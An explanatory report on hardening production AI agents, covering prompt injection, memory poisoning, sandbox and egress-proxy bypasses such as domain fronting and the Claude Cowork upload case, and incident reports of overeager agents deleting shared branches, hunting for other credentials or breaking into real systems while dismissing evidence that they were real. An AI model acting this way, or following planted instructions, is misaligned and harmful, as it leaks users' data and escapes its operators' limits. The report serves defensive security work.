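# Securing AI agents in production: what practitioners report about hardening and its limits

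## What is a production agent, and how can it cause harm?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal a user has set. The tools might let it run commands on a computer, search a mailbox, browse the web or change records in a database. An agent is in production once an organisation relies on it for real work, with live accounts and data. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 30 widely used agents: 12 chat applications with tools, 5 agents that work mainly through a browser and 13 platforms for automating business tasks.

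When a chatbot goes wrong, it gives a bad answer, but an agent may delete a database. Engineers who run agents therefore put much effort into hardening them, which means changing the system so that attacks and mistakes cause less frequent or less severe harm.

### The loop and its layers

The software around the model, called the harness, runs a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an engineer at OpenAI, describes the loop inside Codex, the company's coding agent. In Bolin's example, a user wants to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the code.

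1. The harness puts the user's request into a prompt, together with standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a description of the working folder.
2. The model processes the prompt and generates text, which is either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here it requests a command that prints the README.
3. The harness runs the command.
4. The harness appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole, now longer, prompt back to the model.
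5. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call, for instance that the diagram is in place.

One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The model only produces the text of each call, and ordinary software then executes or rejects it, so engineers can add a check before a call runs. But whatever a tool returns goes into the same prompt as the user's request and stays there, at least until the harness condenses a long conversation to save space. A sentence from a web page opened in the third tool call can still be in the prompt at the fortieth.

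Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, divides an AI agent into four layers in a letter to NIST, the US standards institute. The layers are the model, the tools it can call, the harness, and the execution environment, which is the machine or container where actions take effect, including its files and network connections. According to the letter, most security testing focuses on the model, but the harness and the environment determine how much damage a failure can do. If a model is tricked inside a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach), it may damage a scratch folder, while the same error with access to stored passwords could expose a company's systems.

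The layers sometimes leave gaps. According to Bolin, the sandbox in Codex covers only the command-line tool that Codex provides. Tools that a user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, must enforce their own limits.

Engineers use the term "blast radius" for the most damage an agent could do with its access if it were compromised or made a mistake. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, splits risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Training and safeguards have made failures rarer, but wider access has increased the possible damage. Anthropic's engineers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which they would have refused to do a year earlier.

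### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is an attack that gives a model instructions its user did not intend. In the direct form, the attacker's text comes in through the user's own input, for instance because someone has persuaded an employee to paste it. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the text in a web page, document or email that the agent later reads. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term, traces it in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) to SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. He distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to say something that embarrasses its maker.

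*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is the harder of the two to prevent. Programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep a visitor's text separate so that the database never interprets it as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives a sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one, and nothing in that operation distinguishes instructions from other text. Suppose a recruiter asks a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden a line in it telling the model to approve the application. The model may comply. David C sees a good chance that nobody will ever fix this properly, and advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged helper that an outsider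 can talk into misusing its privileges.

Developers label each part of the prompt with a role, such as system, user or tool, and train models to rank instructions by role. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested how well 14 open-weight models follow that ranking. They gave the models harmless but conflicting instructions, such as five ways of capitalising a field name, and delivered them as an operator's policy, a configuration file, a user's message, a tool result or a saved note. In one trial, Qwen3-8B followed the instruction in the tool result over the other four.

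The order of conflicting instructions often mattered more than their rank. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first in 72 to 95 percent of the replies that followed either one. When the instructions were in separate messages, that share was only 23 to 63 percent. When an operator's policy came first and later instructions conflicted with it, every Qwen model followed the later instructions in most cases, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed the policy in most of the conflicts in which they acted at all. At most 2.9 percent of the replies flagged or hedged the contradiction. The tests included no attacks and no leading commercial models, so the figures show how loosely the tested models follow the ranking rather than how often an attacker would succeed.

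*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines models' internal activity to explain why prompt injection works. The researchers wrapped identical web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from that activity. Because only the labels differed, the probe could not learn to associate a role with a style. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b. Style outweighed the label: the probe gave passages written like the model's own reasoning an 85 percent probability of being reasoning, both under the correct label and when the researchers relabelled them as the user's words. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the probe measured the least role confusion to 70 percent where it measured the most.

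### Four causes of dangerous action

An attacker is only one possible cause of harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* appeared in March 2026 alongside a feature that lets a second model approve a coding agent's actions. The paper distinguishes four causes, with examples from the company's log of internal incidents.

An overeager action is a harmful step that goes beyond what the user authorised, taken by an agent that is trying to help. One agent, asked to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a codebase), listed those on the shared server and issued a command to delete them. Another hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes another that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing but chose a role with full control of the cloud account. Such behaviour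 is hard to catch because it resembles competent problem-solving.

An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges how far the effects of its action will reach, for example by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy or a colleague's branch for its own. This seems to be what happened when a user typed "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have been someone else's.

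The third cause is prompt injection, and the fourth is a misaligned model. In March, "misaligned" meant that a model pursued a goal of its own, and Anthropic's engineers wrote that they did not see this in practice. By September, the company was applying the term to its own models, after examining four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. It found biased reasoning, in which models explained away evidence that their surroundings were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task, but no goals beyond the assigned exercise. Under the March definition, these cases look like extreme overeagerness, so the term has broadened and its meaning can differ between reports from different months.

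The cause matters more for diagnosis than for defence, since blocking the action works in all four cases. The list is also incomplete. The May article on containment regroups the risks as user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers, which covers users who tell an agent to skip an annoying check. An agent can also cause harm without breaking any rule. The letter to NIST gives the hypothetical example of an agent that is barred from the personnel system but works out salaries from budget documents and offer letters it is allowed to read. Anthropic argues that incident-response guidance built around intruders has no category for this.

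### Poisoned memory and compromised tools

Planted text can affect an agent in later sessions, because many agents keep notes such as preferences, summaries and methods that worked. Memory poisoning is the corruption of those notes, which leads the agent to act on a false premise long after the source has gone. An attacker can cause this by planting misleading content in documents that the agent processes during routine work. An agent can also corrupt its own notes by saving a wrong inference and treating it as settled. Anthropic points out that in either case the input passed the defences long before the agent acts on it, and the resulting action looks like normal reasoning from trusted context.

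A compromised tool can run malicious code, as any bad software can, and its output goes directly into the agent's prompt, where it can carry instructions. Users can inspect a tool installed on their own machine and pin it to one version, but the operator of a remote tool can change it after users approve it. A tool that has not been compromised can still return malicious data. Anthropic's engineers give the example of a connector to the code-hosting site GitHub that passes malware checks and then loads a README in which someone has planted instructions.

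### The email example

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes an attack on an agent that handles someone's email. A stranger sends that person an email with hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the stranger. The agent reads the email and follows the instructions. The attack works because the agent is exposed to untrusted content, has access to private data and can communicate externally. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta.

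If the agent handles mail only from senders the user trusts, a stranger's message never enters the prompt. The agent can't follow instructions planted in that message, and it can still search and send. But it also can't handle enquiries from new customers, and an attacker who takes over a trusted sender's account can still plant instructions.

If the agent instead loses access to the inbox and can read only the message in front of it, the model may well follow the instructions in that message, but it will find nothing worth forwarding. It could still send mail in the user's name. The user, meanwhile, can no longer ask it to look up what a client agreed to last month.

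Alternatively, a team can leave reading and searching unrestricted but let the agent send only to approved recipients. The agent can still gather sensitive messages, but it can't send them to anyone else. This works only if the agent has no other way to get data out, which is hard to ensure. Willison counts loading an image, calling a web service and offering the user a link to click as ways to do this, so a team that restricts outgoing mail but leaves the agent an open browser gains very little.

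Each limit makes an agent somewhat less useful, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, and developers such as Meta have based design rules on choosing between these limits. The trifecta describes data theft, but an agent can also cause harm by deleting the wrong folder, which requires neither an attacker nor outgoing email.

How a team imposes a limit also matters. A control is deterministic if ordinary software enforces the same rule whatever the model produces, as when a mail server refuses every recipient who is not on a list. A control is probabilistic if it depends on a model's judgement, which is sometimes wrong. Examples include a second model that screens outgoing messages for suspicious content and a prompt instruction to ignore strangers. Practitioners measure such errors with the false-negative rate, the share of dangerous actions that a check lets through, and the false-positive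 rate, the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Tuning a check to lower one rate tends to raise the other.

David C wants designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards. The Forum's brief recommends adding probabilistic ones, because an agent with only fixed limits may not be useful enough. Fixed rules can also miss leaks. A list of approved recipients stops an agent from sending a password to a stranger, but not to an approved colleague who should not have it.

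### Who the practitioners are

Much of the evidence about agents in real use comes from people who build, deploy or operate them, or test them by attacking them. Some are engineers at AI laboratories or security staff at companies that use agents. Others belong to red teams, which attack a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses, or work independently and report flaws for a reward. They know things that no benchmark measures, but they have reasons to publish only part of what they know.

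The laboratories that report on AI agents also sell them. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it supported the decision with its own tests and with outside work it had commissioned, including a comparison in which Claude did better than a competitor's agent. The figures may still be accurate, and the company's article on containment describes several of its own security failures in detail, but outsiders can seldom check such claims. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index, and only four of the 30 agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. They invited every company to correct its entry, and four sent substantive comments.

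Candid accounts can also be wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic described the break-ins it then knew of as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that their targets were simulated. It withdrew that interpretation in September and admitted that it had relied too much on the models' own statements.

Red teams attack systems that the owners have chosen to test, and the attacks are harsher than those systems face in daily use. Anthropic warns that the miss rate from a red-team exercise by the British firm Apollo Research does not apply to real traffic. The threats in Anthropic's letter to NIST also came from research and red-teaming "rather than observed incidents".

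Some failures are barely publicized. The researcher Guan and colleagues showed that a single prompt injection pattern worked on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. SecurityWeek reported that all three companies confirmed the findings and paid rewards of $100, $1,337 and $500 respectively. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, none of them published a security advisory or requested a CVE, the public catalogue number that customers usually rely on to learn of known flaws in their software.

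## What do teams that run agents do to secure them?

Teams that run agents mostly protect themselves by limiting what the agents can do. They often do this to make the agents reliable, and it also gives them some security. The broadest evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main survey results cover 86 systems in production or in a pilot. Every survey question was optional, so many of the percentages are based on far fewer answers.

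### Short runs and read-only agents

Of 60 respondents with deployed systems, 68 percent said their agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47 percent said fewer than five. Prototypes and research systems run for longer. In 16 of the 20 interviewed teams, developers also fix the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that prepares insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It works through each subtask by itself but can't change its goal. Only one team let an agent explore freely, and it ran the agent in a sandbox and used automated tests to check the results.

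Interviewees set the step limits because complex problems and unpredictable planning made long runs unreliable and because each step adds delay, not as a security measure. A short run gives a planted instruction less time to cause damage, but an agent needs only a few steps to find a sensitive email and forward it.

Security comes in more directly where teams restrict what an agent can touch. The interviewees described four ways of doing this:

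- Six teams allow their agents only to read. One of these agents investigates outages, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, which engineers then carry out.
- Three teams keep the agent in a sandbox or a simulated environment. An agent that migrates old code, for instance, makes and tests its changes in a mirrored copy, and the changes reach the real codebase only after software has verified them.
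- One team built a layer of simplified commands between the agent and its production tools. The agent can use only those commands and never sees how the tools work underneath.
- One team gives the agent the same permissions as the person using it. The team still finds this difficult, because the agent can get around the restrictions when tools and documents have conflicting permissions. A search tool might, for example, index files that the person asking is not allowed to open.

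These groups add up to 11 teams, or fewer if any team used two of the methods. The interviews were open-ended, so the remaining teams may have had controls they didn't mention.

Read-only access prevents an agent from deleting a database but does little to stop it from leaking the contents. This matters because 69 percent of the surveyed systems retrieve confidential or sensitive data, though fewer than 30 respondents answered that question. Interviewed teams handle privacy largely through contracts. For instance, a team that builds healthcare agents has agreements that forbid model providers from training on its users' data. Such agreements restrict the provider, but they don't stop an attacker from planting instructions in a document to make the agent leak data.

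Many teams also limit who can use the agent. Of the surveyed systems, 52 percent mainly serve an organisation's own employees, and 40 percent serve external customers. Several interviewees had chosen to start internally, where mistakes do less harm and a colleague can step in. Anthropic first released its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, to about a thousand subscribers, and used what it learned to build safeguards before opening the product to all paying users. Staged release limits the number of people a failure can affect, but an agent used by employees still reads outside email and web pages if its job requires them.

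### Does security come second?

Pan and colleagues conclude that practitioners put the quality and correctness of an agent's output ahead of security. In interviews, teams told them that security followed from design choices such as read-only access, and few described separate security mechanisms. These priorities are understandable for a tool that coworkers use under supervision.

The survey is weaker evidence. In it, 29 people with deployed systems ranked five broad categories of challenge. "Core technical performance", which includes reliability and speed, came first for 11 of them (38 percent). Security had no category of its own. The survey grouped defence against manipulation with testing and the integration of older systems, and privacy with compliance and user trust. Pan and colleagues cite the low rank of compliance and user trust as a sign that security is a secondary concern, but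 their definitions put attacks in a different category, which ranked higher.

The sample is also skewed. The researchers recruited through their professional networks, a Berkeley course and several industry events, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Companies that had abandoned their agents, or whose lawyers refused an interview, are largely missing. The researchers advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. The interviews are more useful for understanding why teams make certain choices, such as using a fixed workflow instead of a more capable but less predictable agent.

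### Which controls do agent products offer?

Product documentation is another source of evidence. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) compared 59 academic papers, 21 agent systems and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. They identified mechanisms that involve a person, even if only to state the task, and sorted them into five kinds.

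| Mechanism | What it does | Systems (of 21) | Papers (of 59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope limits | Restrict the files, tools or network addresses an agent can reach | 16 | 4 |
| Runtime approval | Pauses the agent until a person accepts or rejects an action | 15 | 5 |
| Written policies | Set rules for what the agent may do | 14 | 13 |
| Trust labels | Mark data or tools as more or less trustworthy and restrict actions accordingly | 0 | 8 |
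| Intent checking | Compares the agent's actions with the user's request | 0 | 5 |

The figure for written policies is probably too high. The detailed table behind it has 14 rows for production systems, but three are for Claude Code and two are for Cursor, another coding tool, so it covers 11 different systems. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues refer to "14 production policy layers", which suggests that they counted layers and reported them as systems.

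The policies also differ greatly in strength. The researchers count five of the 14 layers as plain-language instructions that the model is expected to follow. One example is Claude Code's CLAUDE.md file, where a user can write standing instructions for a project. A prompt injection that contradicts such an instruction may override it. Claude Code's list of blocked commands also counts as a written policy, but it is a deterministic control.

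Ordinary users usually write policies in plain language, which work only if the model follows them, while developers and administrators can write configuration files or code that software enforces. People without programming skills or administrator rights therefore tend to get the weakest protection, and Wang and colleagues found no easy way to move from plain-language policies to enforced ones.

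Products often combine two or three layers of scope limits, such as a list of blocked commands and a sandbox. The weakness is that in most products these limits only loosen during a session, because each time a user clicks "always allow", the agent can do a little more. Wang and colleagues found only two systems that let anyone tighten the limits again, Cursor's administrator policy and the open-source agent OpenClaw, although their appendix adds that a user can also edit Claude Code's settings.

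These counts describe features that vendors offer, and a team may leave any of them switched off. The 21 systems include both finished products, such as Codex, and toolkits for building agents, such as LangChain. A toolkit may support approval prompts that none of its customers use. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 had built their agents without an outside framework, partly because some employers prohibit certain external libraries. Those teams had to build any controls themselves.

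### Are trust labels and intent checks really absent?

Wang and colleagues put great weight on the two zeros, which look less solid on inspection. They call the 21 systems a natural experiment in which companies all independently settled on human oversight because it was more reliable than automation.

The count of zero for trust labels depends partly on the definition. Salesforce's Einstein Trust Layer labels data internally, but Wang and colleagues excluded it because users never see the labels. Their zero therefore means that users do not work with trust labels in any of the products counted. They ask why even the least laborious labelling schemes have not been adopted, and suggest that people do not naturally think of a data source as trustworthy or untrustworthy. A simpler possibility is that other companies, like Salesforce, use labels without showing them to users. The count relies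 on public documentation, which would often not reveal this.

The survey counted no products with intent checking, but at least one product in its sample had it. Claude Code's auto mode, released in March 2026, a month before the survey's cut-off, uses a second model to compare the agent's proposed actions with what the user asked for. That matches the definition of intent checking, which covers any system that uses the user's ordinary request as its security standard. The survey's entry for Claude Code lists remembered approvals and automatic approval inside a sandbox as ways to reduce approval prompts, but omits auto mode.

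One could classify auto mode as runtime approval with a model as the approver. Wang and colleagues note a similar overlap for one of the academic designs they reviewed. Even under that classification, auto mode would contradict their broader statement that no deployed system relies on a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe. It is also more than a marginal exception, because it is now the default. Companies have evidently begun to try using models to judge a user's intent, though whether models can do this well enough is a separate question.

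A missed feature is not surprising, because two researchers independently classified only a fifth of the material. One of them then classified the rest while the other made spot checks. A few such errors would make little difference to the large counts for scope limits and approval, but a single missed feature would make a count of zero wrong.

### What do companies recommend?

In January 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, asked the industry about agent security in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It received more than 80 substantive comments in March. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) summarized them in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, which NIST published in May. Respondents widely agreed that agents present new security threats and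 that these concerns are holding back adoption. They also agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting. The roles they saw for government included implementation guidance, information-sharing and the promotion of standards.

Individual filings support this, though they differ on how new the threats are. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that many of the underlying questions, such as how to control access and monitor actions, are old. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) lists unsafe configuration, including weak authentication, among its four main concerns and calls this a basic lesson of traditional cybersecurity. Anthropic reports that companies in regulated sectors want to use agents but have no standard way to measure how exposed they would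 be to prompt injection.

*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a Technology Policy Institute review of the filings, found that respondents most often recommended combining least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task needs), isolation, and oversight of the agent while it runs. These respondents included the consulting firm Booz Allen and the security company Palo Alto Networks. The interviewed teams take a similar approach, but the filers put more weight on monitoring. Even supporters of monitoring consider it immature, and several filers, including the monitoring software vendor Splunk, said that standards for logging agents' actions are underdeveloped.

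Respondents differ more on how to put the principles into practice. None of those cited here wants to do without fixed rules, but they disagree on how far to rely on them. Wallsten and Oh Lam list the Frontier Model Forum, Perplexity, Elastic and CrowdStrike as calling for at least one deterministic layer outside the model. This slightly oversimplifies the Forum's position. In its filing, as in its brief, the Forum asks for both kinds of control, and the reason it gives in the filing is that conventional controls do not cover risks in the model and harness. The software trade group BSA told NIST that fixed policies are difficult to enforce when an agent keeps switching between tools, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

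Companies also differ on human approval. ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Okta want a person to check consequential actions, and Docusign gives the example of an agent that renews a million-dollar contract without a checkpoint. Anthropic would keep approval of individual actions as a backstop, but it expects people to click through the prompts once an agent takes hundreds of actions in a session. It prefers that users review a plan before work starts and that the agent pause before steps that are hard to undo. A team could combine these positions by requiring approval only for the few actions with the highest stakes, but someone would still have to decide which actions qualify.

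The dispute over identity has the most obvious commercial stakes. Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy and Cloudflare, among others, want each agent to have its own verifiable identity, with limited credentials that an organisation can revoke quickly. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for logging in, calls identity infrastructure a critical and underexamined part of agent security. Anthropic agrees that agents should identify themselves to websites, but warns that intermediaries between agents and websites could use the information to block agents or charge them by default, which would give honest developers a reason to conceal what their agents are. Okta sells identity services, Cloudflare is one of the intermediaries, and Anthropic wants its agents to reach the open web. Wallsten and Oh Lam note that the company whose design NIST adopts would gain a lasting advantage.

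Trade associations want guidance to remain voluntary. CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, argues that overly prescriptive or blanket rules could hold back useful agents without making them meaningfully more secure. Anthropic also opposes mandated designs, arguing that nobody yet knows which will work best. Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that guidance will stay voluntary in practice. Courts may use a published NIST standard to judge whether a company was negligent, and government buyers and insurers may start to require it. Companies would then have little choice but to comply.

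The filings are limited as evidence of practice because a company that recommends least privilege to NIST does not necessarily apply it to its own agents. The comments are also public, which gives companies a reason to leave out weaknesses in their own defences. Many of the filers sell the kind of product they recommend.

### Precautions that developers invent for themselves

Some precautions come from individual developers rather than from products or employers. For *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues recruited 15 professional software engineers between November 2025 and January 2026. They interviewed the engineers, then watched them complete a coding task with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent.

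Participants described security habits they had worked out on their own. Some restricted the agent's permissions, some kept prompt templates that spelled out security requirements, and some waited until the code worked and then asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained. Bappy and colleagues judged these habits effective when developers applied them, but neither tools nor employers supported the habits, so each developer had to take the initiative.

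Of these measures, only restricting permissions limits what the agent can do. The templates and follow-up questions are meant to make the code safer, and they depend on the model's answer. A model that missed a flaw while writing the code may well miss it again when asked. Secure code matters to anyone who later runs it, but it doesn't protect the developer's machine from an agent that has read a planted instruction.

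In the coding task, no participant put security requirements in the first prompt, not even those who had explained the relevant vulnerabilities in the interview shortly before. If participants considered security at all, they did so later, when they reviewed the assistant's code. How long a developer had worked with AI did not reliably predict performance. The session, including the interview, lasted about an hour and used an assigned task, so participants may have taken less care than they would with their employer's code. The study covered fifteen people, some recruited through other participants, so it can show that these habits exist but not how common they are.

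### How far has practice moved since 2025?

The finding that most agents stop for a person within 10 steps is more than a year old, and no comparable survey has repeated it. By March 2026, CNAS was reporting that people had historically been closely involved in agents' work, but that long autonomous runs were increasingly common. Anthropic reported that experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupt the agent more often. With experience, people seem to shift from checking every step to watching for signs of trouble. Auto mode has since removed many of the remaining approval prompts.

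Most of this evidence concerns coding agents, whose work, unusually, can be checked quickly with tests. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed also included people automating insurance claims, human resources and customer care, where an error may go unnoticed until, for example, a patient's approval is delayed. Those teams gave unpredictable planning as one reason for keeping runs short, and better models weaken that reason. The security and compliance requirements of older systems also limited what several teams could deploy, and better models do not remove those requirements.

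Teams may also update their agents more slowly than the models change. Developers in the study had tuned their prompts and tests to a particular model's behaviour, and switching to a newer one could break a working agent, so at least one team kept old models running alongside new ones. An AI agent that handles insurance tasks in a fixed sequence may therefore work much as it did in 2025, while a programmer at the same company leaves a coding agent running for hours.

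## How are an agent's files, network access and credentials restricted?

Deterministic controls can restrict which files a coding agent can change, where it can send data and which credentials it can use. These restrictions limit the damage the agent can do when it runs unattended for hours.

The red team at the chipmaker NVIDIA spent about six months attacking agents, from interactive coding tools to assistants that are always on. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, from July 2026, reports that the agents it managed to exploit typically had the same faults:

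- Nobody had restricted who could talk to the agent.
- The agent's tools could run arbitrary code.
- Nothing limited its outgoing network connections.
- It had access to passwords and tokens in plain text.

NVIDIA recommends eight controls and ranks access control first, followed by a sandbox, egress control (limiting which outside addresses a system can send data to) and keeping secrets away from the agent. Most of the agents it tested were chat agents, and it does not say how many it tested or how many had each fault.

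NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from January, covers coding agents on a developer's own machine. It lists egress control as mandatory, along with blocking writes outside the project folder and changes to configuration files. It does not list access control as mandatory, presumably because a tool on a laptop usually has one user.

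To fix a bug for a developer, an agent might have to install a package (code that someone else has published), run the project's tests and open a pull request, which proposes its changes to colleagues. It must therefore run outside code, connect to outside addresses and use a credential for the company's code, which is much the same access an attacker would want.

### Who can instruct the agent, and with whose permissions?

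The chat service or harness first checks who sent a message, and drops it before the model sees it if the sender isn't on the agent's list. NVIDIA's testers found several agents that held individual employees' credentials but answered any authorised user of the internal network. The testers could misuse those credentials through the agent, and could often extract them and use them elsewhere. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to test.

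An access list does not help when an authorised user passes on an attacker's text. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic sent an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 runs. The model had no obvious reason to refuse because the request came from an authorised user, and Anthropic concluded that only file boundaries and egress control would have stopped the attack.

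A shared agent should also have no more access than the person asking. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* describes guidance from AWS (Amazon's cloud business) and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. The guidance recommends using the company's existing permission system to limit each query to what the user may see, and filtering the results before they reach the prompt. The model then never receives records the user isn't allowed to see, so it can't be persuaded to reveal them. Some teams instead list each user's permissions in the system prompt, but a user can talk the model out of following them.

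In the bug-fix example, a developer from another department could not use the agent to change code that they can't change themselves. But the developer who asked for the fix may have access to many projects, and an agent that inherits all of that access has far more than it needs to fix one bug. AWS's *Agentic security* therefore agrees with Okta that each agent needs its own identity, and adds that its credentials should be temporary and that every request needs separate authorisation. Anthropic expects that the eventual solution may combine the agent's own identity with permissions inherited from the user.

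### Which files can the agent read and change?

NVIDIA's January guidance recommends that the operating system enforce file limits, because the harness can inspect a command before it starts but can't see or control other programs the command may then start. Attackers use this to reach a restricted tool through an approved one. An operating-system sandbox, such as Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux, applies the same limits to the command and every program it starts.

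A write limit confines file changes to the agent's workspace, usually the project folder. Without it, malicious code could alter the scripts that run whenever the user opens a terminal, or replace a common program with a malicious copy. The altered script or program would remain after the session and could later run with the user's full access.

Limits on reading are often looser. By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read most of the computer, including files that hold credentials, according to the October 2026 version of Anthropic's documentation. Users have to name the files they want to protect or turn on a setting that blocks reads outside the working folders. NVIDIA recommends such a block but does not treat it as mandatory. Even a strict block leaves secrets inside the project exposed. *Secure agent setup*, a guide from the open-source project Apache Magpie, warns that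 an attacker who knows of such a secret can get the agent's own file-reading tool to load it into the prompt.

That tool is outside the sandbox. Like the sandbox in Codex, Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. The file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments) run with the user's normal access or follow separate permission rules. The sandbox is also off by default, and if it can't start, Claude Code normally runs the commands without it. When the sandbox blocks a command, the model may retry it outside the sandbox, and if a rule already approves the command, the retry runs without a prompt.

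Administrators can require the sandbox for everyone, prevent Claude Code from starting without it and forbid those retries. Anthropic advises running the whole program inside a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox to cover the other tools as well. OpenAI (2026) describes similar central settings for its own staff, who can run Codex only in a read-only mode or one that limits writing to the workspace. However, its rules let common harmless commands, such as viewing a pull request, run outside the sandbox without approval.

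Many sessions run without a sandbox. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) reports that only a third of requests to the coding tool Cursor on supported platforms ran in its sandbox in February 2026.

### Why do configuration files need their own protection?

Some workspace files control the agent itself by defining hooks, listing the commands that start MCP servers or giving the model standing instructions. Hooks and server start-up commands often run outside the sandbox, so an agent that can edit these files can use them to escape it. If the files are part of a shared project, the agent's changes also reach everyone who copies the project.

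NVIDIA wants software to block agents from editing their configuration files, even with the user's approval, so that only a person editing a file directly can change it. Claude Code's sandbox protects its settings, hooks and server lists in this way. Users can't exempt individual files and can remove the protection only by turning off file isolation entirely.

Cursor also protects its main configuration, but the macOS profile that Haugland published exempts the folders for rules, commands and skills. A user may reasonably ask the agent to write a new rule there. However, NVIDIA warns that such files can let an attacker keep steering the agent in later sessions.

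Write protection also doesn't protect against a malicious hook that was already in the project when the developer downloaded it. NVIDIA lists this among the gaps that remain after its mandatory controls. On Linux, Anthropic's standalone sandbox identifies the files to protect only at launch, so it doesn't protect the configuration of any project the agent downloads later in the session.

### Where can the agent send data?

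Under a default-deny policy, an agent can connect only to addresses that someone has approved. In Claude Code's sandbox, a command can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards traffic and checks each requested host name against a list of approved hosts. The list starts empty. If a host isn't on the list, the proxy refuses the connection or waits for a decision.

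Restricting outgoing network access stops malicious code from sending files to an arbitrary server and blocks the outgoing connections attackers use to control a machine remotely. NVIDIA's testers report that where these limits were tight, they had to work entirely through the agent. They had to keep the conversation on course, get past its output filters and start again when the agent began refusing, which slowed them down and made the results less reliable. Their post gives no measure of the delay. The testers still obtained credentials, because the agent printed them in its chat replies.

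A proxy restricts network access only as tightly as its list of allowed hosts. NVIDIA says a person should approve every exception afresh, because one legitimate approval can enable later abuse. But Claude Code and Codex both let users approve a host or a type of action for a whole session. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent lists the extra hosts that a command needs, and a second model decides whether to open them for that one command. The proxy strictly enforces that decision, but the model making it is probabilistic. In the mode that skips permission prompts, the proxy by default allows every host that nobody has explicitly denied. Organisations can prevent all of this by locking the list.

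The host name check can be bypassed because, by default, the proxy relies on the name the program supplies and does not look inside the connection, which is usually encrypted. Anthropic, Apache Magpie and Docker, whose sandboxes use a similar filter, all warn of domain fronting, in which traffic that appears to go to a permitted host ends up at another. A proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic offers stronger protection, but the team must install and manage its certificates. Name lookups can also carry data out, so NVIDIA advises limiting them to trusted servers.

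An attacker may be able to steal files through a permitted address, without disguising the destination. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, has to connect to Anthropic's own service to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder to that account. The proxy let the files through because they were going to a permitted address.

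Anthropic now describes an entry on the list as a "capability grant", because it lets the agent use every function available at that address. The company fixed the problem by adding a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. It also points out that the failure was in a component it had built itself, and that the established isolation software held.

### Why are file and network limits inadequate alone?

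Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, which introduced sandboxing in Claude Code in October 2025, argues that file and network limits depend on each other. If an agent can connect anywhere, it can send out any file it can read, including keys to other systems, even if its write access is limited.

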